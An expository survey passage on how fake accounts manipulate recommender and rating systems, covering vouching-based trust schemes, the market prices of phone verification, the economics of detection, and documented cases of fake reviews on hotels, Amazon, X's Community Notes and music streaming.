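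*Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) describes the system that Tournesol has used since September 2023. Users get full trust, a score of 1, if their email address is from a domain where people can't easily open many accounts. A World Health Organization address would qualify, but one from the free provider Proton would not.

Trusted users can vouch for others. If a user with a trust of 1 vouches for k people, each of them gets 0.8/(5 + k), which is about 0.13 when k is 1 and 0.08 when k is 5. A user who vouches for 1,000 fakes gives them about 0.8 in total. The fakes can then vouch for more fakes, but Hoang and colleagues prove that one user's vouches can never add more than four times that user's own trust to the system.

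Suppose Mallory fools a fully trusted user into vouching for her and nobody else. She gets 0.13 of a vote, and her fake accounts can get at most another 0.53 in total, so this attack edge is worth at most about two thirds of a full vote. An honest newcomer with one such voucher also gets only 0.13.

Tournesol still gives people without any trust a small say. For each video, the extra voting power it gives to people with little or no trust totals at most 2 votes plus a tenth of the total trust of those who compared the video. If 50 fully trusted people have publicly compared a video, 10,000 fakes without vouchers would share at most 7 votes. Honest newcomers have to share the same 7 votes, so the fakes would leave them almost nothing. If no trusted user has compared the video, the fakes can control all the voting power, which is at most 2 votes. The formula that combines users' scores lets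 2 votes move the result by at most about 20 points on a scale from −100 to 100.

Hoang and colleagues tested the system on simulated users, and its scores became more accurate as the share of trustworthy users rose. But every user who started with full trust was honest, and untrustworthy users apparently received vouches only from one another. If so, the untrustworthy users had zero trust, and the test provides little evidence about what happens when honest people vouch for fakes. The evidence that the system protects against that comes from the proof.

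By September 2024, more than 10,000 active Tournesol users had made over 190,000 comparisons of 35,000 videos. These seem to be the latest published totals. Each video had appeared in about 11 comparisons on average, which leaves many videos dependent on very few people. Tournesol updated its browser extension in May 2026 and was still asking for more contributors. The Firefox version has about 2,000 users.

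### Web3Recommend

In *Web3Recommend*, Madhwal and Pouwelse (2023) built a recommender for MusicDAO, a music-sharing app with no central server. It takes random walks from a listener to a song they have played, then to another listener who played it, and so on. It recommends the songs these walks visit most often. A walk can move from a song to another listener only if the previous listener trusts that person. A listener's trust in someone grows when that person's choices lead to songs the listener then plays.

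Two penalties limit the influence of fakes. Each walk has a 10% chance of stopping at every step, which makes long chains of fakes useless. A song also loses 80% of its score if nearly all the walks that reach it pass through the same listener, as they would if that listener controlled the fakes promoting it.

Madhwal and Pouwelse tested this on listening records from the Million Song Dataset. They had a trusted listener add a chain of fake accounts. Without penalties, the score of that listener's songs kept rising with the number of fakes, but with the 10% chance of stopping, it levelled off. When half of all users were fake, the penalties reduced the fakes' influence but didn't eliminate it. When about 60% were fake, the rankings became effectively random.

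The data contained no real trust links, so Madhwal and Pouwelse created links between people with similar tastes. The test is therefore weak evidence of how easily fake accounts could earn trust. They added the recommender to MusicDAO as a proof of concept but report no results from real attacks.

### Where the first trust comes from

Madhwal and Pouwelse acknowledge that a new user needs some trusted accounts to start from and could end up trusting fake ones. They expect people to find their first trusted accounts through friends or get them from the app. Every other system here also needs a starting point.

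In SybilLimit, Alice uses her own account as the trusted starting point, so nobody has to appoint one. But she and her friends must exchange secret keys outside the system, preferably in person, so each of them certifies a few acquaintances instead of relying on a central certifier. SybilLimit doesn't help someone who has no friends on the service.

A site with one ranking for everybody has to choose the starting accounts itself, and that choice determines whose votes count. Tournesol leaves much of that choice to the organisations that issue email addresses, an example of what Douceur called implicit certification.

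Vouching is therefore better understood as a distributed form of certification than as an alternative to it. It is also weaker, because Bob's friends can confirm that they know him but not that he has no other account. If he has one circle of friends at work and another at home, each can honestly vouch for a different account. Douceur showed that colluding parties can get any number of invented identities past a rule that requires a fixed number of vouchers. SybilLimit and SumUp limit that number based on friendships, but they don't restrict each person to one account.

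Vouching can still extend certification to people an authority doesn't cover. A service could give full trust to users with proof of personhood, a credential showing that its holder is a distinct human, and let them vouch for others. Tournesol already does something similar with email addresses, and its cap on each user's influence limits the damage if some users vouch for fake accounts.

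## What fake accounts cost to buy

Most platforms send newcomers a code by phone rather than asking them to find someone who will vouch for them, because a working phone number is harder to get than an email address. Sellers charge about 10 cents to get an account past this check on many platforms. At that price, 20 fake ratings cost $2 and 10,000 accounts cost $1,000. What an attacker gets for the money depends on how the recommender combines ratings.

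### The Cambridge index

The sellers run thousands of SIM cards or use virtual numbers from internet telephone services. They receive the platform's verification code by text message and pass it to the customer, who can then finish registering. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which tracks the daily price of this service for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

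The researchers identified 17 sellers and focused on the ten with the most web traffic. According to COTSI's *Methodology*, a script collects each seller's price and stock for every combination of country and platform, and the index averages the prices, giving more weight to larger stocks. Four of the ten sellers supply the data at a time, with others in reserve. These are asking prices, so they don't show how many verifications anyone bought. The stock figures are less reliable than the prices because the researchers suspect that several sellers resell other sellers' phone numbers, so the same number may appear twice.

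The averages below cover the year to July 2025 and come from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

| Country (all platforms) | Average price | Platform (all countries) | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | TikTok | $0.11 |
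| Russia | $0.08 | Instagram | $0.10 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules. Identity rules seem to raise prices even where SIM cards are cheap. In Turkey, for example, registration links a number to the buyer's passport, and verifications also cost more. One SIM card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms, so sellers recover its cost on the services most in demand and can sell verifications for the rest for very little.

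Strict rules in one country do little to protect a platform that accepts numbers from everywhere. Someone promoting a product on Instagram can register with a British number, and other users won't see where it came from. But WhatsApp and Telegram accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so an account meant to pass as local needs a local number. In the 30 days before 61 national elections between summer 2024 and summer 2025, verification prices rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram, while the researchers found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram. The need for local numbers probably explains this difference. The increases suggest that demand rose, but they don't show who was buying.

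Prices for phone numbers from the same country also vary widely by platform. In December 2025, The Jerusalem Post reported that a US number cost about $3 for WhatsApp and 8 cents for X. Governments have begun to act against the sellers, with limited success. Britain passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025, but temporary British numbers for verifying accounts were still on sale in September 2026, according to *The new threat from Russia and China is in your mobile phone* (2026). Sellers stopped offering Russian numbers in September 2025 after Russia banned registration on someone else's behalf, but kept selling numbers from other countries.

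### Twitter accounts in 2012 and 2013

Long before the index existed, Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013), in *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, bought 121,027 Twitter accounts from 27 sellers over ten months, with Twitter's permission. The median price was 4 cents, at a time when Twitter did not require a phone number. Facebook accounts cost about 10 cents without phone verification and between 45 cents and $1.50 with it, while verification alone cost 10 to 25 cents. Verification with a British or American number costs about the same today as it did then, so more than a decade of anti-fraud work doesn't seem to have made this check much more expensive to pass.

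Thomas and colleagues also tested how mass suspensions affect the market. They worked out how the sellers' software generated names and filled in registration forms, and used those patterns to find several million suspected fakes. Twitter disabled 95% of the fraudulent accounts the researchers had traced to the 27 sellers. Asking prices barely moved, but 90% of the accounts the researchers bought immediately afterwards were already suspended when they arrived. Without refunds or replacements, a buyer paying 4 cents an account would have spent 40 cents for each one that worked.

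The Cambridge researchers' attempts to verify fake US Facebook accounts succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and more than 90% of the time with another. If every attempt costs 10 cents, each successful verification costs about 48 cents with the first seller and 11 cents with the second. Much of the difference comes from the type of phone number, because platforms now recognise and block many virtual numbers.

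### Renting accounts by the click

An attacker can buy engagement from fake accounts that someone else runs. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, regularly does this to see whether platforms remove the fake engagement. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the latest test, in which the researchers published 126 posts on seven platforms between September and November 2025 and ordered likes, comments, shares, views and followers for them. More than 30,000 fake accounts delivered about 100,000 engagements.

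Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues put the cost at €252, or about a quarter of a cent per engagement. They give the same total for a separate test involving advertisements, so the figure may not be exact. It is still far less than the $3,000 it would cost to verify 30,000 new accounts at 10 cents each. This is probably because sellers use the same accounts for many customers. The accounts in the test were also promoting cryptocurrency scams, politicians and praise for China's armed forces. An attacker who needs each account only once may therefore pay much less than the Cambridge index suggests.

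Prices depend on how much the account has to do. In 2022, €10 bought 90,000 views, 10,000 likes or 200 comments, so one comment cost as much as 50 likes or 450 views. A star rating without text probably costs closer to what a like does than what a comment does. In an earlier test, NATO StratCom COE estimated that more than 90% of bought engagement served commercial purposes.

These tests show what the money delivers, but they don't measure whether the fake likes changed anyone's recommendations.

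### What a verification price leaves out

The other costs of registering are mostly small. *ProCAPTCHA*, a paper on telling people from software, reports that people can be hired to solve the puzzles on registration pages for as little as $1 to $3 per thousand. At those rates, the puzzles add at most 0.3 cents to the cost of an account. Internet addresses can cost more, because platforms notice when thousands of registrations come from one place, and some ban an address after a failed attempt. Sellers in the Twitter study registered 79% of their accounts from different addresses, and the largest seller had tens of thousands of addresses available on a single day.

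Buyers also value older accounts, because platforms are quicker to disable a new account that behaves oddly than an old one. Sellers in the Twitter study kept accounts for a median of 31 days before selling them, and one supplied accounts that were nearly a year old. Passing the phone check isn't always enough, since WhatsApp says it also screens users by "technical and behavioral signals" (*Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers*, The Star, 2025).

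Buyers also have to replace accounts that platforms remove. Five weeks after Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues bought engagement, platforms had removed an average of 50.4% of the accounts that delivered it, compared with 13% in 2024. The share ranged from 4% on TikTok to 96% on the Russian network VKontakte. At the average rate, keeping 1,000 accounts running for a year would require about 5,200 replacements, raising the cost from $100 to about $620. Some sellers in the Twitter study replaced accounts that didn't work for free, but only within 48 hours.

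An attacker who only needs ratings to stay in the data may not have to replace accounts that a platform removes. Bluesky removed 55% of the fake accounts but none of their engagement. VKontakte removed nearly all the fake accounts but left about 70% of their engagement.

The largest omission from these prices is the cost of believable activity, which a new account needs before a collaborative filter gives it much weight. Language models have made that activity cheaper to produce. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues built a system that wrote posts, illustrated them and published them on all seven platforms without human help. They found that €10 would buy thousands of generated images.

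### One more account, or one more account that matters

An attacker can gain more influence over a plain average by buying more accounts. Under Tran and colleagues' SumUp, the attacker may have to fool another real person instead. Under DSybil or the influence limiter, each account must first give the target user useful recommendations. Sellers can't build that record in advance, because each target user judges accounts separately.

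Sellers already charge more for accounts that can reach people. Accounts ready to run advertisements cost considerably more than ordinary ones on every platform where Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues compared the two. Manipulators also seem to be relying less on volume and more on where their comments appear. An analysis in the same report by the security company Cyabra found that newer fake accounts spend less time promoting one another and more time commenting under posts by journalists and influencers, where real people will see them. A budget measured only by the number of accounts would not reflect this change.

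### How detection changes the bill

Vu, Papaioannou and Aberer, in *Impact of Trust Management and Information Sharing to Adversarial Cost*, calculated how many fake ratings it takes to push a bad product to the top of a ranking. In their model, a product's score is its positive ratings minus its negative ones, and honest users make a mistake 5% of the time.

Suppose the two leading products have 1,000 honest ratings each and the attacker's bad product has 200. Each leading product gets 950 positive ratings and 50 negative ones, for a score of 900. The bad product gets 10 positive ratings and 190 negative ones, for a score of −180. Closing the gap of 1,080 takes 1,080 fake accounts, which cost $108 at 10 cents each.

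If the platform detects and discards a share γ of the fake ratings, the attacker has to submit more of them to get the same number through. With x₁ honest ratings for the leading product, xₖ for the attacker's and an error rate of ε, Vu and colleagues find that the attacker needs

(x₁ + xₖ) × (1 − 2ε + εγ)/(1 − γ)

accounts. The εγ term appears because the detector also discards some honest mistakes, which makes the scores slightly more accurate.

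| Fake ratings detected | Accounts needed | Cost at 10 cents each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,080 | $108 |
| 50% | 2,220 | $222 |
| 90% | 11,340 | $1,134 |
| 99% | 113,940 | $11,394 |

Detecting half the fakes only doubles the cost, so most of the benefit comes from catching the last few. The formula assumes that the detector catches every fake with the same probability, regardless of how many there are or how they behave. The detection rate could fall sharply against accounts designed to avoid the detector, as it did in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments.

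Guaranteeing a high detection rate also takes a lot of work. In the one detector that Vu and colleagues describe in detail, a trusted person rates a random selection of products, and the system discards the ratings of anyone who disagreed. To detect half the fake ratings, that person has to evaluate half the catalogue. Vu and colleagues accept that methods requiring less work may exist. They also found that a platform can make unpopular products harder to promote by concentrating its detection on them.

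Two platforms can raise an attacker's costs further by telling each other which accounts they have caught. In the model, this helps when both have good detectors and the attacker doesn't have enough accounts to attack the platforms separately. Phone sellers reuse SIM cards across platforms, so shared information could expose some of them. But an attacker who can buy a new account for 10 cents will rarely be short of accounts.

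### Budgets at 10 cents an account

Suppose a product has 1,000 honest ratings averaging 3, and an attacker adds ratings of 5. The table shows the new average next to the limit on how many bad items Alice could get from DSybil in the earlier example, which has five guides and at most 1,200 honest votes per item.

| Spending | Fake accounts | Average rating | DSybil's limit on bad items |
|---|---|---|---|
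| $0 | 0 | 3.00 | 433 |
| $1 | 10 | 3.02 | 433 |
| $2 | 20 | 3.04 | 433 |
| $10 | 100 | 3.18 | 433 |
| $100 | 1,000 | 4.00 | 467 |
| $1,000 | 10,000 | 4.82 | 533 |
| $1 million | 10 million | 5.00 | 867 |
| $1 billion | 10 billion | 5.00 | 1,200 |

At first, the attacker's effect on the average grows almost in proportion to spending, at about 0.02 of a star per dollar. Each extra dollar has less effect as fakes become a large share of the ratings, but only because the average is already close to the rating the fakes give. By the time the attacker has spent $1,000, the honest ratings have hardly any effect on the average.

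DSybil's limit on the number of bad items Alice might get is logarithmic, so once fakes far outnumber honest voters, each doubling of the attacker's spending raises it by about 33 items. Each item added to the limit costs the attacker about $30 when spending rises from $1,000 to $2,000, and about $15 million when it rises from $500 million to $1 billion. An actual attack may do much less harm than the limit allows.

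But the same accounts can attack other users at the same time. If the service has a million users and the attacker reaches the limit for all of them, the $15 million cost works out to $15 per user. A logarithmic guarantee for each user therefore protects individuals better than the service as a whole.

A good detector of fake ratings helps a plain average much more than it helps a system with a logarithmic guarantee, such as DSybil. Removing 99% of fake ratings makes it about 100 times as expensive to shift an average. With DSybil, the same detector would reduce 10 billion fake votes to 100 million but lower the limit on bad items only from 1,200 to 967. An operator who uses a plain average therefore also loses much more when attackers learn to evade the detector.

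### When accounts are cheap enough

No real market offers unlimited accounts. Sellers advertise millions of verifications for Britain and the United States, so 10,000 should be easy to get, but 10 billion is more than the number of people alive. An attacker who tried to buy 10 billion would drive up the price and would run out of phone numbers long before spending $1 billion.

An attacker needs only one more account than there are honest raters to take over a median or a majority vote. The table gives the cost for an average item in each of the public datasets, at 10 cents an account and at Japan's average price.

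| Item | Accounts needed | At 10 cents | At $4.93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon product | 13 | $1.30 | $64 |
| MovieLens film | 366 | $37 | $1,804 |
| Digg story | 1,240 | $124 | $6,113 |
| Netflix film | 5,656 | $566 | $27,884 |

The supply of fake accounts is effectively unlimited when buying control of an item costs less than the control is worth. A seller who makes $10 on each sale would recover the $1.30 with one extra sale. Even at Japanese prices, seven extra sales would cover the cost of the accounts. Higher prices could protect a popular film from a small seller, but not an ordinary product with a dozen reviews.

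With a logarithmic limit, additional accounts eventually cost the attacker more than they earn. Suppose the attacker earns 1 cent whenever one of DSybil's million users follows a bad recommendation. Doubling the spending can add at most about 33 bad items per user, worth roughly $333,000 in total, so an attacker who has already spent that much on accounts would lose money by doubling it. That sum buys about 3.3 million accounts and raises Alice's limit to 800 bad items, compared with 533 if the attacker had spent only $1,000.

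## Fake ratings on working platforms

At 10 cents an account, a business could manipulate the ratings of most products for very little money. It is hard to establish how many businesses do so, because a well-made fake review looks like a real one. Researchers have compared sites with different rules, watched sellers recruit reviewers, and tested a platform's algorithm on its own data. A criminal case has also exposed one long-running fraud.

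### Hotel reviews with and without a booking

Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier's *Promotional Reviews* (2014) compared reviews of the same hotels on the travel sites TripAdvisor and Expedia. Anyone with an email address could review a hotel on TripAdvisor. Expedia accepted reviews only from customers who had booked at least one night at the hotel through the site in the previous six months. In October 2011 the researchers collected reviews of 2,931 hotels in 50 US cities, about 350,000 from TripAdvisor and 124,000 from Expedia.

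One- and two-star reviews made up 25% of the average hotel's reviews on TripAdvisor and 15% on Expedia. TripAdvisor may attract more critical travellers, so this gap alone doesn't prove that anyone faked bad reviews. Mayzlin and colleagues therefore asked whether the gap was wider for hotels with a competitor within 500 metres, because a nearby competitor gains most from a hotel's bad reputation. A bad hotel should get bad reviews on both sites, and a difference between the two audiences should also affect hotels without a nearby competitor.

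They also looked at who owned the competitor. The owner of 41 hotels who fakes a review helps only one of them, but TripAdvisor may punish all 41 if it finds out. When an executive at one Irish hotel solicited positive reviews, TripAdvisor put a warning on that hotel's page and removed reviews from other hotels in the same group. Small owners have less to lose, so they have more reason to cheat. Guests can rarely tell who owns a chain hotel, so their tastes are unlikely to explain a difference between owners.

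The table shows how much wider the gap was than for an isolated hotel, calculated from the study's estimates. The last column converts this difference into a number of reviews for a hotel with the average of 120 TripAdvisor reviews.

| Hotel next door | Increase in the gap (percentage points) | Extra bad reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, small owner | 4.7 | 6 |
| Chain, small owner | 3.0 | 4 |
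| Independent, large owner | 2.2 | 3 |
| Chain, large owner | 0.4 | 1 |

Independent hotels with small owners also had about seven more five-star reviews on TripAdvisor than chain hotels with large owners. This is weaker evidence of cheating, because TripAdvisor's users may like small independent hotels more than Expedia's do. Adjusting for features such as age, type and location halved the effect, so adjusting for features the researchers couldn't observe might shrink it further. The neighbour effects mostly remained after the same adjustments. A comparison with a third site, Orbitz, gave similar results, though some effects were smaller.

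The method only finds differences between hotels, so it would find nothing if every hotel faked ten reviews. It also can't show who wrote the reviews. Six extra bad reviews might come from six accounts belonging to the owner of a neighboring hotel, or from that owner and five friends.

Expedia's rule puts a price on each rating but doesn't limit anyone to one account. To outnumber the honest reviews of an average hotel, an attacker would need 121 accounts on TripAdvisor, or about $12 at 10 cents each. On Expedia, the attacker would need 43 bookings, or $4,300 at $100 a night. Price may not be the only deterrent, because card payments also let Expedia identify who made the booking, and the study can't separate the two effects.

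A hotel that books its own rooms gets most of the money back, so Expedia's booking requirement for reviewers should discourage attacks on competitors more than self-promotion. It also seems to discourage honest guests from posting reviews. The average hotel had nearly three times as many reviews on TripAdvisor as on Expedia, although other differences between the sites could explain part of the gap.

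### Refunded buyers on Amazon

Requiring a purchase is less of an obstacle to fake reviews when the seller pays for it. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) studied private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit reviewers. A seller posts a photo of a product. A group member buys it on Amazon, leaves a five-star review and gets a full refund through PayPal. For about 15% of the products, sellers also paid reviewers extra, about $6 on average. Sellers wanted American reviewers who had reviewed other products, and usually asked them to wait ten days before posting. Because the reviewer bought the product, Amazon labels the review a "Verified Purchase".

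On an average day in 2020, He and colleagues found 23 of these groups with about 16,000 members each, though some people probably belonged to several. The reviewers are real customers with real purchases, and a seller needs only one review from each of them. A rule of one account per person would therefore leave nearly all of their reviews in place. It would mainly help Amazon keep banned reviewers from returning under another name.

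A review bought by refunding the customer costs far more than a fake account. Suppose a product sells for $25 and costs $15 to make. The seller refunds the $25 plus sales tax and PayPal's fee, receives $23 from Amazon after its 8% commission, and gives up the $15 product. The review therefore costs the seller about $19. An ordinary sale earns $8, so the seller needs 2.4 extra sales to recover that cost. Thirteen reviews, enough to outnumber those of an average Amazon product, would cost about $250 and require 32 extra sales.

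If the product cost $20 to make, each review would need to bring in 8.1 extra sales. At a given price, fake reviews are therefore most profitable for products that are cheap to make, which may also be the worst ones. Attacking a competitor is much more expensive, because the attacker pays the full price and the money goes to the competitor. Fake negative reviews are therefore unlikely in this market, He and colleagues argue.

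### What happened to the products

From October 2019 to June 2020, research assistants identified about 1,500 products whose sellers were recruiting in the groups. The researchers then tracked the products' reviews, prices and sales ranks on Amazon. Few of the products were new or badly rated. When the researchers first saw a seller recruiting, the median product had 45 reviews and had been on sale for five months, and the average rating was 4.4 stars. Earlier campaigns may have raised some of those ratings.

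New reviews per week roughly doubled after recruiting began. New ratings averaged about 0.11 stars higher in the first two weeks, allowing for changes in competing products, but the increase mostly disappeared within a month. Estimated sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20. The products also moved up in Amazon's search results and largely kept their new positions for at least two months after the campaigns ended.

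Sales and ratings fell once the sellers stopped recruiting, and ratings ended up lower than before the campaign. One-star reviews became more common, especially for products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days when the campaign began. Two months after recruiting stopped, more than 20% of new ratings for those products were one star. The most likely explanation is that buyers were disappointed, although some may have given one star to correct a rating they thought was too high.

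Many sellers also cut prices and bought advertising during their campaigns, so comparing sales before and after can't isolate the effect of the reviews. To separate the effects, Sherry He and colleagues used a period in mid-March 2020 when Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual. The sellers of 74 products had started recruiting reviewers at about that time, and those products' review counts barely rose. The researchers compared them with products whose sellers had recruited when Amazon was deleting fewer reviews.

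The luckier products' sales ranks ended up about 31% lower than if they had followed the same path as the unlucky ones (a lower rank means more sales). The 2021 version of the paper reports the same difference as 45.5%, because it uses the luckier products' rank as the base. Neither figure is the percentage by which fake reviews raised sales, since sales don't change by the same percentage as rank.

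The comparison depends on only 74 unlucky products, which were older and had about twice as many reviews as the rest. The researchers matched the two groups to reduce this problem. In March 2020, the pandemic was also beginning to change what people bought, and the analysis accounts for changes that affected all products equally but not for changes in demand for particular kinds. But when the researchers repeated the analysis as if the mass deletion had happened four weeks earlier or later, the difference disappeared, as it should if the deletion caused it.

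Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews of products in the study. Five-star reviews were overrepresented among them, so Amazon was probably targeting fakes. The "Verified Purchase" label did not help identify fakes, because 98% of the deleted reviews had it, compared with 96% of the others. Amazon was also slow to delete reviews. The median deleted review stayed up for 53 days and the average one for more than 100, while half of the campaigns lasted six days or less.

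### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Paid reviewers can push up an average because every rating counts equally. In Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful or not. Instead of counting every rating equally, X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

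*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the algorithm as a form of collaborative filtering that uses past ratings to place each rater on a single scale, which usually turns out to match political orientation. For each note, the algorithm then fits a straight line through the ratings, with the raters' positions on the horizontal axis. The slope shows how much the note appeals to one side, and the line's height at the centre of the scale determines the note's score.

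In this simplified example, left-wing raters are at −0.5 and right-wing raters at 0.5. A rating of "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0.

| Ratings | Share "helpful" | Height at the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 90 on the left say helpful, 10 on the right say not helpful | 90% | 0.50 |
| The same, plus 900 more on the left who say helpful | 99% | 0.50 |
| The first row, plus 10 on the right who say helpful | 91% | 0.75 |

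Adding nine hundred supporters on the left doesn't raise the line, while adding ten on the right raises it by half. The real algorithm also corrects for generous raters and treats scores based on few ratings with caution. X normally shows a note only if its score is above 0.40.

This makes opening thousands of identical accounts useless, but an account's position depends entirely on how it has rated other notes. One party can therefore run accounts that seem to hold opposing views and have them all support the same note. Selvam and colleagues simulated 100 such accounts using X's public data, which contained 127 million ratings of 1.85 million notes. After 100 ratings each, the accounts' positions covered most of the scale.

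The researchers then calculated how many unpublished notes could get past the threshold with fewer than ten added ratings. They got the lower figures by assuming that attackers can reach only the positions the simulated accounts reached, and the higher ones by assuming that attackers can reach any position.

| Notes with a score below | Share needing fewer than ten added ratings |
|---|---|
| −0.05 (rated unhelpful) | 0% |
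| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% to 1.0% |
| 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% to 10.7% |
| 0.40 (all below the threshold) | 27.2% to 31.6% |

The last row overstates the danger, because many notes just below the threshold may be good ones that need more ratings. Publishing a bad note would also attract honest raters, whose ratings might push it back below the threshold.

To rate notes, a person needs a phone number from a carrier that X trusts, among other requirements. Selvam and colleagues put the cost of an account at $3 a month, based on cheap prepaid plans, and the cost of ten accounts and ten ratings at $30.50. An attacker who buys verifications in bulk might pay less. The estimate leaves out X's other safeguards. X checks for accounts that often rate the same notes, which would make it risky to keep reusing the same ten accounts, and it requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side.

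X has since added a defence that doesn't depend on identifying anyone. X asks some contributors to rate particular notes, recalculates each note's score from those ratings alone, and holds the note back if the new score differs too much from the original. If X asked a random 1% of contributors, an attacker would need about 1,000 accounts for ten of them to be asked, which would raise the cost to about $3,000. Steinhardt and colleagues' curation method relies on similar random assignment.

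Selvam and colleagues ran all their tests in simulation and don't report whether the new defence has stopped a real attack. Four of the researchers work on Community Notes for X's parent company.

Attackers can also try to keep good notes hidden. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) ran X's published algorithm on simulated raters, a minority of whom deliberately marked down helpful notes. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) reports that, in simulations, 5% to 20% of raters can suppress chosen notes if they coordinate. The simulated raters followed the algorithm's assumptions about how people rate, so the percentage needed on X could be higher or lower. Since late 2025, X has used a second model to publish some notes with fewer ratings. This publishes notes sooner but may also reduce the number of accounts an attacker needs.

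*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) proposes giving more influence to raters who are better at recognising good notes. On 45 million real ratings, the method needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match the current algorithm's accuracy on widely seen notes, and simulated attacks changed scores much less. An attacker could still earn influence by rating well at first. On Community Notes, that influence would affect what everyone sees, rather than only what one target user sees, as in DSybil.

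### Songs played by bots

Music services pay royalties according to how often people play a song, so someone can upload songs and have fake accounts play them. Many recommenders also treat plays as ratings, so the same accounts could affect what other people hear.

Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, created thousands of fake accounts on streaming platforms between 2017 and 2024, according to *Music Streaming Fraudster Gets 18 Months in Prison* (Cowen, 2026). *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M* (Compton, 2026) reports that he used up to 10,000 accounts at a time and collected more than $8 million. If he ran 10,000 accounts throughout, each brought in about $116 a year. That would easily cover a 10-cent verification, although he may have had larger costs, such as subscriptions.

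In one month of 2023 the accounts played Smith's songs 80.9 million times, or about 270 plays a day for each of 10,000 accounts, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026). But Smith had hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs. Even with only 200,000, each song would have averaged about 400 plays that month, so no single song had to look unusually popular.

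A music distributor flagged Michael Smith's streams as abuse in March 2018, but he kept receiving payments for years, according to Novaknown's *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026). Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in March 2026, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison that October, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). The case shows that thousands of fake accounts can stay active on large platforms for years. Prosecutors focused on stolen royalties, so the case provides little evidence about whether the fake plays changed anyone's recommendations.

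The streaming service Deezer targets songs instead of accounts. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that Deezer has detected more than 42 million AI-generated tracks and excluded them from recommendations. These tracks make up 1% to 3% of plays on Deezer, but in 2025 up to 85% of those plays were fraudulent. If both figures applied to the same period, fraudulent plays of AI-generated tracks would be at most about 2.6% of all plays.

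Excluding these tracks keeps them out of other people's recommendations no matter how many accounts play them. But it also excludes AI-generated music that people enjoy, and it does nothing about fake plays of songs by human musicians. Deezer's figures cover only the fraud it has detected.

### Why removals don't show how many fakes remain

Platforms often publish the number of fake accounts they have removed, but estimating how many are left also requires knowing what share of fakes the platform catches. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues measured that share using accounts they knew were fake, and it ranged from 4% on TikTok to 96% on VKontakte. The table applies these rates to a platform that has removed a million fake accounts.

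| Share of fakes caught | Fakes before removal | Fakes remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 1.04 million | 42,000 |
| 50% | 2 million | 1 million |
| 4% | 25 million | 24 million |

The same announcement is therefore compatible with either 42,000 or 24 million remaining fakes. Even a measured detection rate may not apply to other fakes. The accounts in the test worked for many customers at once, which probably made them easier to catch than an account that rates one product and then becomes inactive.

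A rising number of removals is just as ambiguous, because detection may have improved or attackers may have opened more accounts. If an attacker keeps 1,000 fakes running and replaces them all each week as the platform removes them, the platform can report 52,000 removals a year without reducing the number in use. The number of accounts also doesn't show how much harm they did, because a thousand fakes might have rated nothing or taken over the ratings of 70 ordinary products.

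Similarly, nobody outside Amazon knows how many of the reviews it deleted were honest, or how many of the remaining 57% were paid for.

### Defences without certification, and the fraud nobody sees

Amazon's mass deletion of reviews in March 2020 is probably the best evidence that a platform can stop fake ratings without certifying anyone's identity. Sellers who recruited fake reviewers around that time got almost no lasting increase in reviews, and their sales ranks worsened. Amazon seems to have targeted particular reviewers, so it didn't need to know which sellers were cheating. But Amazon deleted reviews at this unusually high rate only temporarily, and the study doesn't show how many honest reviews it removed.

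Expedia's booking rule also seems to have worked, at least against competitors. The evidence that Community Notes' defences work comes from simulations. None of these cases tests a recommender that protects each user separately, as DSybil does.

Surveys of large, established platforms make defences against fake accounts look more effective than they are on a new site, because such surveys tend to miss platforms that failed. Researchers study Amazon, TripAdvisor and X partly because these platforms survived long enough to collect millions of ratings. Digg's relaunched site closed after about two months, partly because it couldn't keep out bots, and left far less data behind.

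The fakes that researchers can study are also unlikely to be typical. He and colleagues could only follow sellers who recruited in groups that a Facebook search would find. Well-known brands hardly ever appeared in those groups, but they may use more private channels. Tran and colleagues inspected Digg stories that their system had flagged. Half showed no obvious sign of an attack, and there was no way to tell whether the votes for those stories were honest or better disguised.

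In February 2004, an error on Amazon's Canadian site revealed the identities of its book reviewers, and a number of them were the books' own authors and publishers, as Mayzlin and colleagues recount. Brett Hollenbeck, one of the researchers who studied the Facebook groups, told Nautilus that this type of fraud appears wherever there is a financial incentive for it. He still buys cheap products that may have fake reviews, but he ignores Amazon's reviews for larger purchases.

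## Certifying that each account belongs to one person

None of these platforms limits each rater to one account. Expedia requires a booking and X requires a phone number, but one person can have several of either. A certifier, the kind of trusted authority Douceur thought necessary, would give each person a single credential, and a recommender could then allow one account per credential. An attacker would have to rent, buy or steal another credential for each fake account.

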